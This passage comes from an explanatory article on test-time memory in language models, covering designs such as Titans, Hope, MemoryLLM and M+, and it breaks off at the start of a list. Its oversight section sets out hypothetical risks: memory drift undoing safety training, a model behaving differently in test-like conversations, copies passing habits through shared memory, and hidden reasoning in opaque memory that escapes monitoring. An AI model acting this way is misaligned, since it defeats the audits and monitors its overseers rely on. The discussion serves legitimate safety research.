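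Behrouz and colleagues also tested memories of one to four layers. Deeper ones predicted text better at every length but trained more slowly, roughly in proportion to their depth. Accuracy on long texts fell from 92.7% to 85.3% when a single matrix replaced the deep memory, to 85.6% without the forgetting gate, and to 87.1% without momentum. Tang and colleagues found the opposite effect of depth in their TTT models, so its benefit may depend on the rest of the design.

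These comparisons don't include a trained Titans model with its updates switched off during use. Tandon and colleagues did make that comparison for their end-to-end model.

### What other researchers found

Titans came out without code, which made its results hard to check. For *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built their own version and had to guess at several details, including the number of attention layers and whether memory blocks can be stacked. Their models were small and read at most 512 tokens at a time, so they could not test the claims about long texts.

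The memory did help predict the next film a user would watch, raising a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, but a standard transformer-based recommender scored slightly higher, at 0.45. Splitting the input into chunks hurt performance, and the memory only partly made up for the loss. On one forecasting dataset, the memory alone had an error of 0.487, lower than those of two established methods but higher than the 0.420 reported in the Titans paper. Di Nepi and colleagues attribute the gap to their lightweight implementation and to the design's sensitivity to tuning.

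They also tested learning during use. After training a model on 30% of a news collection, they froze everything except the memory and let it update on unseen articles. Fifty passes changed accuracy only in the fourth decimal place, and further passes slowly made it worse. They suggest that the frozen layers produce keys and values that no longer suit the memory as it changes. The test differs from normal use, in which a Titans memory reads a text once and then answers questions about it. The result is evidence against the idea that such a memory gradually makes a model better at its task, but it is weak evidence about whether the memory can recall a date.

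*Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026), by researchers in Germany and Singapore, provides stronger independent support for the update rule. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with essentially the Titans equations, taking gradients at the start of each chunk of 512 tokens. They then replaced the separate momentum and forgetting values for each token with one average per chunk. At 8,000 tokens, the model's success at finding a hidden passkey fell from 95.4% to 6.8%, no better than that of a model with only a short attention window. Its perplexity on ordinary text was as good as before, so good perplexity does not rule out a complete failure of long-range recall.

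The same models were much weaker when the hidden item was a number in more natural text. The best version found it 40.6% of the time at four times its training length, compared with 97.4% for Titans' context version. This is a reason to be careful with the higher figure, though not a failed replication, because the two designs differ in their attention and training.

Surprise may also be the wrong criterion for some tasks. *On Memory* (2025) compares memory designs in world models, which predict the next frame of a video. Titans memories did worse than the baseline on most measures of image quality, although they had a lower error in the model's internal representation. One proposed reason is that the memory keeps novel information, while the next frame depends mostly on recent frames.

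One of the inventors has since shown that the memory can be added to a model that has already been trained. *Titan-Llama* (Pan and Behrouz, 2026) froze the weights of a released 1-billion-parameter Llama model. It restricted attention in the first four layers to short segments and gave each of these layers a Titans memory for everything earlier. The trained parts made up about 1% of the model's parameters. The model with memories answered 40.5% of questions about long stories correctly, compared with 23.9% without them, and 40.8% of questions about patient records, compared with 14.5%.

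At 32,000 tokens, twice the longest training text, Titan-Llama found a single hidden item 78.7% of the time, against 99.3% for the original model with full attention. When it had to answer several queries about the same text, it scored 34.5% against 83.5%. The later layers kept full attention, so these figures don't measure the memories alone. The frozen Llama model was already public, so anyone with the weights could have added a test-time memory that a pre-release audit would not have examined.

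### MIRAS and ATLAS: other ways to write

The next papers from the Google group changed how the memory is updated but not how long it lasts. *It's All Connected* (2025) introduces MIRAS, a framework that describes a sequence model by four choices: the structure of the memory, the loss it minimises, how it retains old contents, and the algorithm that updates it. Titans, for example, combines a multilayer perceptron, squared error, a forgetting gate and gradient descent with momentum.

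Changing the loss changes which inputs affect the memory. With squared error, the gradient grows in proportion to the error, so a single contrary token could bring the one-number memory close to zero. One of the three MIRAS models, YAAD, uses a Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. If the switch comes at an error of 1, the gradient in the example can't exceed 2. The first three tokens have the same effect as before, but the fourth now leaves M at 0.65 instead of 0.09. Google's post recommends this for messy inputs, where one typing error shouldn't distort the memory. The drawback is that a real correction, such as a new deadline, also takes longer to register.

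The other two models are MONETA, which uses different mathematical norms for the loss and for forgetting, and MEMORA, which constrains the memory to behave like a probability distribution so that each update stays controlled. *It's All Connected* reports that all three outperform transformers and linear recurrent models on various tasks.

Titans fits its memory to one token at a time. *ATLAS* (2025) instead uses an "Omega rule" that fits the memory to a stretch of recent context together, so two similar deadlines could influence the same update rather than the newer one overwriting part of the older. ATLAS also expands the keys to increase the memory's capacity, and replaces plain gradient descent with an optimiser called Muon.

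Muon converts the accumulated change S into approximately the nearest semi-orthogonal matrix, whose independent directions all have equal strength. If S is a single number, the nearest such matrix is 1 for any positive change and −1 for any negative change, so the update keeps the sign of the surprise but loses its size unless a gate scales the result afterwards. In a full matrix, the gradient still determines the direction of the write, and a large gradient still counts for more within S, but a more surprising input no longer automatically produces a larger update.

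MIRAS and ATLAS make the memory hold more or resist bad inputs better while it exists, but neither moves anything into lasting parameters.

### Nested Learning and Hope: several update speeds

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) considers how long memory lasts. It describes a model as a set of nested learning processes, each with its own update frequency. A transformer has only the two extremes. Attention adapts to every new token, while the MLP layers, which hold much of the model's knowledge, never change after training. The paper compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories and perceives the present but can't form new long-term memories.

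Nested Learning addresses forgetting with a "continuum memory system", a chain of MLP blocks that update at different intervals. Each block adds up its gradients over a fixed number of tokens, then applies them together. Suppose one block updates every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000, and the user mentions a grant deadline at token 400. Attention can use the date immediately. The faster block learns from it at token 1,000, but by token 10,000 that block has updated nine more times and may have lost the date. The slower block then makes its first update, using gradients from all 10,000 tokens, perhaps a dozen of which come from the sentence about the deadline.

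Slow blocks therefore suit information that recurs, and they are unlikely to retain a date mentioned once. But a slow block may still hold something that a fast one has lost, and *Nested Learning* suggests that the model can partly recover forgotten knowledge this way. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) presents the approach as a way to reduce or even avoid catastrophic forgetting.

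Hope, the model built on this plan, combines the continuum memory with a version of Titans that learns its own update algorithm, which Behrouz and colleagues call self-modifying. Titans has a fixed rule for writing to memory, which an auditor could test. If the rule changes as the model reads, that test covers only the rule's starting form.

With Hope, material learned in use can reach the MLP blocks, which normally stay frozen in a transformer. How long it remains there depends on how rarely the slowest block updates and whether an operator resets it between users. Behrouz and colleagues later found, in *Language Models Need Sleep*, that updating the slowest block more often hurt performance on long texts because it made the most stable memory less stable. They also report that Hope scored almost perfectly on BABILong with up to 10 million tokens.

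The same paper describes Hope's limits. Passing knowledge down the chain postpones forgetting but adds no capacity, so later material eventually overwrites earlier material. The process also favours whatever the model retrieves repeatedly. Catastrophic forgetting can still occur when all the blocks update at the same time.

### Mela: consolidation within a text

*Mela* (Chen, 2026), published in May by the company MusubiAI, also borrows the idea of fast and slow memories from neuroscience. Its two memory modules use the Titans rule together with Muon. The smaller module keeps detail, and the larger one is meant to capture the gist. The smaller module takes four steps for each step of the larger one, and the pair repeats this cycle four times before passing the result to the language model.

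Unlike in Hope, "fast" and "slow" here refer to the number of processing steps the modules take on the same text. The slower module doesn't keep its contents for longer. Chen calls the process memory consolidation, but the design doesn't transfer the result to parameters that would outlast the text.

Mela depends heavily on its memory, because the language model's attention covers only one chunk of 2,048 tokens and everything from earlier chunks has to come through the memory modules. Chen trained versions with roughly 400 million, 800 million and 1.2 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens, using texts of 4,000 tokens, and tested them on texts of up to 32,000. Mela's perplexity rose only mildly, while a comparable transformer's rose about tenfold. That transformer had none of the usual techniques for handling texts longer than those it was trained on, so a large gap is unsurprising. Perplexity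 is also a weak test of recall, as the experiment with averaged momentum showed.

### Sleep: from memory to new parameters

The October 2026 sleep framework from Google Research goes furthest towards making memories last. During sleep, the model receives no new text and processes what it already holds. The underlying paper, a version of which has been public since September 2025, divides sleep into consolidation and "dreaming".

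Consolidation happens just before an update that might overwrite a fast block's contents. Suppose the block holds the grant deadline. The system computes the update without applying it, then sets up two versions of the model. The "teacher" is the current model, with the deadline still in the fast block. The "student" has the updated fast block, plus a small new set of weights, called a low-rank expert, in the next slower block.

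The student and teacher then both generate text, and training adjusts the new expert until the student's predictions resemble the teacher's. The student also continues passages written by the teacher, and training rewards it for matching their meaning and wording. The student's other weights stay frozen, which protects older knowledge. When training ends, the system applies the postponed update, clears any experts that earlier sleeps had added to the fast block, and switches on the new expert. If the transfer worked, a slower block now stores the deadline.

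The model gains active parameters as it sleeps, whereas Titans has a fixed-size memory that overwrites itself. In practice, a developer would include the spare parameters from the start and keep them switched off until needed. Activating them for new material also keeps it separate from the old, at least at first. An operator who saved a copy of the model before each sleep could see exactly which weights consolidation had changed, though not what those weights meant. Later sleeps make the changes harder to trace, because they distil experts into slower blocks and clear the originals.

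In the dreaming stage, the model writes practice texts based on new information. It brings in randomly chosen experts to mix unrelated knowledge with the new material. The system selects promising texts, fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each, and rewards the model for writing those that improved a copy's performance. This builds on SEAL, an earlier method in which a model generates its own training data.

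Behrouz and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions about passages it no longer had in front of it. After training on 200 passages, it answered as follows:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 36.2% |
| Full sleep, four memory levels | 46.2% |

Most of the gain disappears without dreaming, so the model's self-written exercises matter more here than the transfer between blocks. Even with the full method, the model answers fewer than half the questions correctly, so a user who mentioned a deadline once could not rely on the model to know it after a sleep.

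Consolidation has a clearer benefit when a model learns one thing after another. In another experiment, models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages absent from their training. A model that relied only on its context lost most of its gains when it learned both in sequence, while Hope with three consolidation stages did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately.

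Sleep can also change a model's reasoning ability. When used to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, it raised the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 73.8% to 79.2%, compared with 76.6% for the best alternative. The experiments used fairly small models, and Google has not described a product that uses sleep. But the results show that the same procedure can store facts and alter abilities, which makes it closer to continued training than to keeping notes.

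Sleep also creates the pause that Titans lacks. While the model takes no outside input, a developer could test the new weights before letting it resume, much as Cursor tests each new checkpoint of Composer. Behrouz and colleagues propose the pause for consolidation and self-improvement. They argue that a continually learning model has no clear border between training and test time. An audit before release would cover only the weights such a model had before its first sleep.

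## MemoryLLM: a pool of vectors that the model rewrites itself

Titans and its successors write to memory with gradient steps. *MEMORYLLM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a memory that needs no gradients during use. The model reads a passage as usual, and the system adds some of the vectors computed during reading to a fixed-size pool. It then drops the same number of older vectors, chosen at random.

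The rest of the model is Llama 2 7B, an open model with 32 layers, whose weights stay fixed during use. Each layer has its own 7,680 pool vectors of 4,096 numbers each. That makes 32 × 7,680 × 4,096, or about 1.007 billion numbers, roughly a seventh of the size of the model. (The paper prints 1.066 billion, which doesn't match its own dimensions.)

### One update, layer by layer

Suppose a passage of 512 tokens includes the sentence about the grant deadline. The first layer places the 256 newest vectors from its pool in front of the passage and processes everything together, so the passage's tokens can attend to those vectors. The output for the passage goes on to the second layer. The last 256 vectors of that output are also added to the first layer's pool, replacing 256 old entries chosen at random. Each later layer does the same with its own pool.

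One update replaces about 34 million numbers, a thirtieth of the pool. In this example, the 256 new vectors are computed at the positions of the passage's second half. If the deadline comes in the first half, it enters the pool only to the extent that attention carried it into the vectors of later tokens.

In each layer, the tokens of a question attend to all 7,680 vectors, much as they would to earlier tokens. MemoryLLM reads and writes in separate operations, unlike Titans, so a question changes the pool only if the operator also runs an update on that question.

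Random deletion is as likely to remove a deadline as small talk, but it leaves the surviving vectors intact. Wang and colleagues also tried merging old and new vectors, but this often damaged both, and the model could not fully recover even what it had just stored.

### Training the model to use the pool

Wang and colleagues trained the model on web text for three days, using eight GPUs. The model practiced next-word prediction in three kinds of exercise. In the simplest, the system splits a document in two, writes the first part to the pool, and has the model predict the second. Half the time, gradients flow back through the write, which trains the model to produce useful vectors. In those cases, the model reads only the new vectors, to save hardware memory. The rest of the time, it reads the whole pool, but no gradient passes through the write.

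In another exercise, the model writes all but the last segment of a long document into its memory and then has to predict the last one. The third exercise adds segments of other documents just before the last segment, so that the model has to use information from further back.

The pool keeps its new contents after each training step, so the model is trained on a pool that has already been updated many times. This should help the model keep working after many more updates.

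### The forgetting curve

At each update, every old vector has a 256 in 7,680 (one in thirty) chance of being deleted. After n further updates, the expected share of a passage's vectors still in the pool is (29/30)ⁿ.

| Updates since the passage | Share of its vectors left | Vectors left per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 256 |
| 10 | 71% | 182 |
| 20 | 51% | 130 |
| 30 | 36% | 93 |
| 100 | 3% | 9 |

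Enlarging the pool or writing fewer vectors per update slows forgetting. But when Wang and colleagues wrote only 128 vectors at a time, accuracy right after the write fell from 46% to 34% on one set of questions and from 39% to 25% on another.

The curve shows how many of a fact's vectors remain, but the fact may become unusable before the last one is gone. To measure this, Wang and colleagues wrote a passage containing the answer to a question into the model's memory, followed it with other passages, and then asked the question. They used 2,250 questions from SQuAD and 1,004 from NaturalQA, two standard question sets, and every answer was a few tokens long. After 20 updates, the model still did better than without the passage, but worse than the curve predicts. Wang and colleagues suggest that a partly damaged memory may not be enough to produce the exact answer.

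### Editing facts, and 650,000 updates

Model editing means changing one fact in a model without disturbing others. Wang and colleagues wrote 2,000 false statements from the CounterFactual dataset into the memory and tested each with the original question, a paraphrase, and questions about unrelated facts. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three results, so a low result on any one test lowers it sharply.

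| Method | Edited fact | Paraphrase | Unrelated facts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryLLM before the edit | 15.7 | 17.6 | 82.1 | 22.6 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 99.7 | 96.9 | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| ROME (direct edit of a weight matrix) | 82.6 | 75.2 | 55.8 | 69.2 |
| IKE (new fact placed in the prompt) | 99.8 | 96.2 | 45.4 | 70.7 |
| MemoryLLM after the edit | 98.5 | 82.2 | 57.0 | 75.3 |

MemoryLLM has the best score, but with considerable side effects. Writing a false statement to the pool cut accuracy on unrelated facts from 82.1% to 57.0%, even though no slow weights changed. On zsRE, an easier dataset, accuracy on unrelated facts rose slightly, from 54.8% to 57.1%, and MemoryLLM scored 79.2, compared with 69.8 for the next-best method.

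Wang and colleagues also tested whether the model would break down after very many updates. They repeatedly wrote the SQuAD and NaturalQA passages to the pool in random order, each time asking about the newest passage. Accuracy showed no decline over 650,000 updates, a figure rounded up to "nearly a million" in the abstract. This is good evidence that the update mechanism is stable, but it reveals little about other changes in the model's behaviour, because they reused a few thousand encyclopaedia-style passages and asked only about the latest one.

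### M+: keeping the vectors that drop out

*M+* (Wang, Krotov and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to MemoryLLM and has the same first author, Yu Wang. It reports that MemoryLLM struggles to recall anything it read more than about 20,000 tokens earlier. The test used filler passages of 300 to 500 tokens. If each passage took one update, between 10% and 26% of the original vectors would still have been in the pool after 20,000 tokens.

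M+ moves deleted vectors to a long-term store in the computer's ordinary memory instead of discarding them. The store holds up to 150,000 vectors per layer and, when full, drops the oldest. When the model answers a question, each layer retrieves 2,560 vectors from the store, puts them in order of age, and adds them to the 10,240 in its main pool.

A small retriever selects which stored vectors to bring back. One network turns the question's hidden states into a query, another gives each stored vector a short key, and the retriever picks the vectors whose keys best match the query. Wang and colleagues wrote the earlier parts of a document to memory, recorded which vectors came from them, and trained the retriever to match the document's final part to those vectors rather than to older ones.

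M+ could still recall facts after more than 160,000 tokens. Some of the improvement came from a newer base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and from more training on long texts. With those changes but no long-term store, recall lasted for about 50,000 tokens on SQuAD and 30,000 on NaturalQA. The tests were fairly small, with 100 questions from each dataset.

With about 81,000 vectors in the store, the retriever found only around 30% of those written from the relevant passage, though chance would give 3%. On six question-answering tasks with shorter documents (up to 16,000 tokens of input), M+ averaged 32.8, slightly below the 35.8 scored by Llama 3.1 8B, which uses ordinary attention. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to random deletion and to M+ processing text in chunks of 512 tokens, which prevents tokens in one chunk from attending directly to all earlier ones.

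The long-term store in M+ can also keep private information for longer. A user's deadline fades from MemoryLLM after a few dozen updates even if no one deletes it, but its vectors could remain in M+ for roughly 300,000 further tokens, since each 512-token chunk adds 256 vectors to the store. The paper warns that such models could keep sensitive information "for unintended durations".

### SELF-PARAM: writing into the slow weights

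A third paper led by Yu Wang, *Self-Updatable Large Language Models by Integrating Context into Model Parameters* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025), uses no separate memory. It presents SELF-PARAM, a method for training a passage into the model's own weights.

The method starts with two copies of a model. The original has the passage x in its prompt, and the copy doesn't. Training changes the copy's weights until it gives nearly the same probabilities as the original:

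θ′ = the weights θ̂ that minimise the average over texts s of KL[ P(s | x, θ) ‖ P(s | θ̂) ]

Here θ stands for the original weights, θ̂ for the copy's weights, and KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In SELF-PARAM, the texts s are 50 questions and answers that a language model writes about each passage, plus random web text that helps preserve the model's general abilities. Wang and colleagues estimate that this takes about twice as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning. Google's sleep framework later used a similar teacher and student to move knowledge between blocks.

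They stored 100 or 500 passages at once and then asked questions about them. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1, for models based on Llama 3 8B:

| Method | 100 passages | 500 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the passages | 0.105 | 0.097 |
| Fine-tuning on the passages | 0.107 | 0.088 |
| MemoryLLM | 0.144 | 0.084 |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 0.308 | 0.286 |
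| SELF-PARAM | 0.437 | 0.422 |
| The right passage in the prompt | 0.537 | 0.509 |

MemoryLLM does poorly here, even allowing for forgetting. This version had 12,800 vectors per layer and so lost 2% of the old ones at each update. If each passage took one update, about 43% of the vectors from the 100 passages should have remained on average. Yet the model gained only about 9% of what it would have gained from having the right passage in the prompt. Like the retention tests, this suggests that facts become unusable well before their vectors disappear, though the comparison is rough because MemoryLLM's extra training may have changed its baseline.

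SELF-PARAM also forgets. When Wang and colleagues trained 20 passages into Mistral 7B one after another, the score for the first passage fell from about 0.5 to 0.33, still well above the unmodified model's 0.14. Without the web text in training, the model became worse at learning new passages. By the twentieth, its score on the passage it had just learned was only 0.27, compared with about 0.5 when training included the web text.

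The method needs no extra storage because it merges each change into the slow weights. The drawback, as with other facts stored in the slow weights, is that the operator has no separate memory to reset.

### Instructions about what to remember

MemoryLLM stores whatever passage it receives. In *Tell Me What To Learn*, Bennett, Zollo and Zemel (2026) trained a version that also takes an instruction in plain language. A clinic could give it call transcripts and tell it to learn when nurses bring in a doctor but ignore the doses mentioned. As in MemoryLLM, the model's weights stay fixed during use and only the memory changes.

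They tested this by giving the model short documents of false facts and instructing it either to learn only facts of a certain type, to learn the facts but refuse to answer questions about a certain type, or to adopt only the document's format. The new version's combined score for facts was 84.1, compared with 38.7 for plain MemoryLLM. On refusals, it scored 93.2 out of 100 and MemoryLLM scored less than 1. MemoryLLM never used the requested format, while the new version used it 67.4% of the time despite never having seen that kind of format in training. The pool can therefore hold rules about how to answer as well as facts.

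When a language model wrote a plain text note containing only what the instruction allowed, it ignored unwanted facts slightly more reliably than the neural memory (84.7% against 77.4%), but it was worse at recalling the wanted facts and never adopted the format. The neural memory kept working over streams of more than 400 documents when M+'s long-term store was added.

Bennett and colleagues also tested whether the instructions affect what the model writes or only how it reads the memory later. They trained another version with gradients blocked at the write step, and nearly all the improvement disappeared, so the instructions do change the contents of the pool.

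Other work in 2026 adds a memory to a model whose weights all stay frozen, even during training. *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder--Decoder LLMs* (2026) compares six small trained adapters that write hidden representations to a lasting memory bank and read them back. Three failed at the smallest memory size, and all six worked at ten times that size. Its follow-up, *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026), describes such a memory as a generalised KV cache that keeps information between sessions.

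### Parameters or hidden states

In the MemoryLLM paper, Wang and colleagues call the pool the model's "self-updatable parameters" and compare updates to the pool with methods that edit weights. The *M+* paper instead classifies the same design as a method that stores knowledge in hidden states, and gives SELF-PARAM as an example of storing it in parameters. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) also separates "latent memory", which includes hidden states and KV caches, from dedicated sets of parameters.

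The pool works more like the second description. Each entry is a layer's output for a particular passage, and it stays the same until the system deletes it. In Titans, by contrast, every write can alter every number in the memory. An operator could label each MemoryLLM vector with its source passage. M+ does this when training its retriever, and Bennett and colleagues group the vectors in their long-term store by source document.

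With such labels, an operator could delete every vector written from the passage about the grant deadline, even without being able to read them. Some trace might remain, because each update also draws on the 256 vectors from the previous update, so information can pass from one passage to the next. Complete removal would still require restoring an earlier copy of the pool and replaying the later text.

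## Three views of what such memory means for oversight

Oversight of a memory such as MemoryLLM's pool depends on whether the memory counts as parameters or as hidden states. Auditors examine a model's parameters before release, but nobody expects them to examine every hidden state that users' text will later produce.

There are roughly three views of what test-time memory means for oversight. Pessimists hold that it is as unreadable as ordinary weights and that audits also miss it. Others could reply that it is only a new form of context, which auditors have never examined either. Optimists think it could help oversight, because developers can copy, measure, reset and train every number in the memory. Most of these writers discuss continual learning in general, so applying their arguments to designs such as Titans takes some care.

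### Weights that nobody has audited

The pessimistic argument has four premises. Auditors learn only about the model they examined. Test-time memory changes that model after the audit. What the memory learns can change the model's abilities and behavior as well as the facts it stores. And nobody can read the memory well enough to tell which of these has changed. It follows that, after enough use, neither the developer nor a regulator knows how the system will behave.

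The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that passes its tests and then learns from users for six months, to illustrate how an audit goes out of date. CodeBot could change in three ways without anyone attacking it. It could pick up hacking techniques from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. It could learn to refuse less often if users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have a good reason. It could also start behaving more cautiously in conversations that resemble a formal test.

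CodeBot is vulnerable because its safety training is in the same weights that later learning rewrites. Titans differs because its slow weights stay fixed during use. The Initiative explicitly excludes "memory" features, meaning those that look up earlier chats or documents in context. Titans falls between CodeBot and these features because its memory is separate but has weights that change. The Initiative considers continual learning at scale in frontier models "pretty far by AI timelines".

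In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026), Samuel Knoche applies the argument to Titans and Hope, observing that much alignment work assumes frozen weights. Guaranteeing that a fixed function behaves safely on every input is already hard. Knoche argues that it is even harder for a function that modifies itself, because verification has no clear stopping point.

Knoche also worries that a model's concepts may change. Safety training teaches a model to avoid deception or harm as the model represents them at the time. If later learning shifts what the model counts as deception, or who it counts as a person, the same training can produce different behaviour. The model may comply with a request it once reliably refused, because it now classifies the request differently.

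Seth Herd had already described a similar process in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025). An assistant trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people might conclude that "people" includes some animals or AIs, and save that conclusion. It would then apply the same stated values very differently. Herd doubts that developers could neatly separate such learning from the kind that makes an assistant useful. The essay's examples involve managed context, retrieval and fine-tuning, so the argument applies to any memory that outlasts a session, including a text file. In a later comment on Knoche's post, Herd wrote that he had become "somewhat more optimistic" about aligning models that keep learning, but was still "not-very-optimistic".

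Stephanie Chan, a machine-learning researcher, argues in the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2026) that current evaluations cost too much to repeat whenever a model changes, and that developers can't keep repeating the reinforcement learning they use to align it. The difficulty depends on how many models there are, how often they update and how large the updates are. Chan asks the audience to imagine that every Fortune 500 company has a model that learns about its business and updates every minute, or that half the world's adults have an assistant that learns about their lives. Frequent testing is also risky, because a model that learns from its tests may adapt to them. But Chan suggests that solving continual learning "in the right ways" could avoid these problems, perhaps by keeping a core of values stable while other beliefs change.

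Such memory also raises the question of who controls the changes. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model and a software company that adapts the model for insurers. An insurance agent then uses the tool for a while and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but was least able to foresee or test for it, while the developer had the expertise but no longer full control.

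### Bounded or unbounded, legible or inscrutable

These worries apply more to some kinds of memory than to others. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), the third of six posts in the series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (2026) on the online forum LessWrong, draws two distinctions that help sort them. It calls updates unbounded if the system can drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that evaluators tested, and bounded if that drift is limited. Updates are legible if people can read what the system has learned, as they can in a text file, and inscrutable if they can't. Both distinctions are matters of degree, and weight updates may turn out to be partly interpretable.

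A short notes file is bounded and legible, while a model that keeps adjusting all its weights on live conversations, with no limit or reset, is neither. Most test-time memories are hard to read, but they differ in how far they can drift. A Gated DeltaNet matrix starts empty with each text, so it has little time to drift. The memory in *ParaTTT* keeps decaying towards its tested starting point, which limits its drift, whereas the moving anchor that Ma and colleagues recommend sets no such limit. A fixed size is not a sufficient safeguard, because a small component can still have a large effect on what the model does.

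The series also distinguishes individual memories from shared ones. If many copies of a model write to the same opaque memory, one copy can pass a bad habit to the rest without any person seeing it happen.

According to the third post, the risks are much more severe when updates are both unbounded and inscrutable. Some of these risks concern a system's goals. Developers choose training material with alignment in mind, but a system that learns on the job learns from whatever the job rewards. The post compares this with people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time. A system might also reflect on conflicting goals and save its conclusions, or acquire goals from other copies of itself through a shared memory.

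The other group comes from losing what the post calls the "last-mover advantage". At present, safety measures are the last thing to change a model before people use it, but once the model learns during use, later changes can undo them. To test such a model, an auditor would have to imitate months of accumulated memories, including events that led to one another. Removing dangerous material from the training data would help less, because a malicious user could supply it afterwards in small pieces. If the model can read and write an opaque memory without producing text, it could also carry out long reasoning that would not appear in the written thoughts being monitored.

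According to the series, companies are somewhat unlikely to release such systems widely because the risks are so apparent, but open-source developers will probably do so once continual learning is common. Competition could then push companies to do the same. Companies might also keep their most changeable systems for internal use and release tested snapshots. The third post expresses cautious optimism that ordinary audits will be enough for bounded learning stored as text.

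### Context in another form

Wilf-Townsend allows for a much less dramatic outcome, in which learning during use is "something like better memory or a longer context window". He mentions this in passing before turning to the dangers, and the papers that introduce these architectures focus on performance. None of these writers makes the full argument below, which is reconstructed from his remark and the technical designs.

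This view begins with the KV cache, whose contents no auditor has examined either, because the cache fills with users' text after release. The auditor tested the fixed parts of the model that turn text into a cache and use the cache to produce answers, and nobody considers that audit invalid when a user pastes in a long document.

Test-time memory also has fixed parts, such as the slow weights that control writing in Titans. The memory keeps updating during an audit unless someone switches it off. If an auditor gives the model a 50,000-token document and then asks for something dangerous, the model answers using memory that the document has already changed. The test therefore covers the update rule as it runs, just as a test of a transformer can cover a cache filled by a long document.

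Schlag and colleagues showed that linear attention gives the same output whether it stores past keys and values as a list or combines them in a single matrix. It would be odd for an audit to be valid for the list but not for the matrix.

The delta-rule memory in a released model such as Qwen3.5 is also small, and it starts empty with each new sequence. An operator can return the whole system to its audited state by clearing this memory. On this view, test-time memory calls for the same precautions as a long context, and a good audit of a frozen model still holds.

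Other writers accept parts of this view but not its conclusion. One commenter on Knoche's post notes that Titans and Hope are "technically sequence modelling architectures", and the LessWrong series treats effective learning within a very long context as a weak form of continual learning. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), distinguish learning in context, in an external store and in a model's parameters. They agree that current audits miss what a model learns in context. But they conclude that evaluators should change how they test all three, and they do not treat the new kind as harmless.

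Pacchiardi and colleagues put test-time training and work by Behrouz and colleagues in the parameter category, which they define as changes that persist across sessions. A memory that the operator wipes after every sequence doesn't fit that definition, even though it is stored in weights.

The comparison with context is weaker for other designs. Hope's update rule itself changes during use, and Google's sleep framework moves material into lasting parameters. An operator could also keep a Titans memory for months, far longer than a cache normally lasts. Another reason for doubt, from Knoche, is that learning in context probably recombines concepts the model already has, while learning in weights might form new ones.

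### Numbers that a developer can copy and change

The optimistic view comes from a general argument about neural networks. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose compares training an AI with raising a child. Parents can't see most of what happens in a child's brain or adjust its connections, so they rely on example, reward and punishment, which work surprisingly well but often fail. Belrose calls a neural network a "white box" because developers have "full read-write access" to its internals.

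This access makes gradient descent possible, and Belrose argues that an AI could hardly trick that process, because a secret plan to harm people would depend on the network's weights. Since the plan would not improve performance, training would tend to replace it with something simpler.

Later in 2023, Belrose and Quintin Pope developed the case in the essay "AI is easy to control". In a passage quoted by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), they point out that researchers can reset an AI's "memories" before each experiment. This makes the results reproducible and stops the AI from adapting to the researchers, which is impossible in experiments on people.

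"White box" is an ambiguous term. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023) objects that there is a "huge gap" between having a network's weights and understanding them. Pope replied that the white-box argument had almost nothing to do with understanding, because a developer can use gradient descent to change what a network does without knowing how the network does it. Byrnes accepts that explaining why a language model chose one word over another could take decades, and that anyone with the model can view and train its weights. He doesn't think either fact is enough to justify optimism or pessimism.

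Belrose and Pope wrote about AI in general, so applying their argument to test-time memory is again a reconstruction. Its premises are that the memory consists of numbers in a known place, that a developer can save and restore them exactly, and that the methods that train a network can also train the memory. In a design such as Titans, everything the model has learned from its users is in the memory. The conclusion is that developers can isolate and correct what the model learned after release more easily than if it were mixed into the slow weights.

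A developer can test and correct an assistant with such a memory in ways that an employer can't with a human clerk. Suppose the assistant has spent a month checking expense claims and has begun to approve some that it used to question. The developer can copy the assistant, give one copy its original memory, and show both copies the same claims. If only the copy with the updated memory approves them, the change in memory is the cause. The developer could then restore last week's version of the memory or train it until the assistant questions the claims again.

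*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists some further benefits, though its main concern is risk. A developer who saw a system misbehave in a new situation could quickly train it to handle that situation better. A system that remembered its past actions could explain them more fully, if it was honest. Memories could give monitors something else to inspect, especially if written in plain language. Even stored activations might be easier to interpret than other internals if each set corresponded to a known text, as in Cartridges. But the post cautions that methods for teaching a system new skills during use may not work as well for alignment.

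Byrnes objects mainly because he expects powerful future AI to learn all the time, as a brain does. Reading the morning newspaper would change such a system's weights and put the results of earlier experiments in doubt. In 2023 he noted that language models didn't have this problem, but a model with test-time memory has it to some degree. Belrose answered that researchers can include learning in their experiments by letting the AI learn in different environments and observing the result. Belrose also argued that unstable learning would damage the AI's abilities as well as its alignment, so anyone expecting hidden harm to alignment alone would need a specific reason.

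Researchers can repeat those experiments on a saved copy, which answers part of the objection. But the results describe the copy, while the system in use keeps learning from people whose behaviour the researchers can't fully predict.

### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions:

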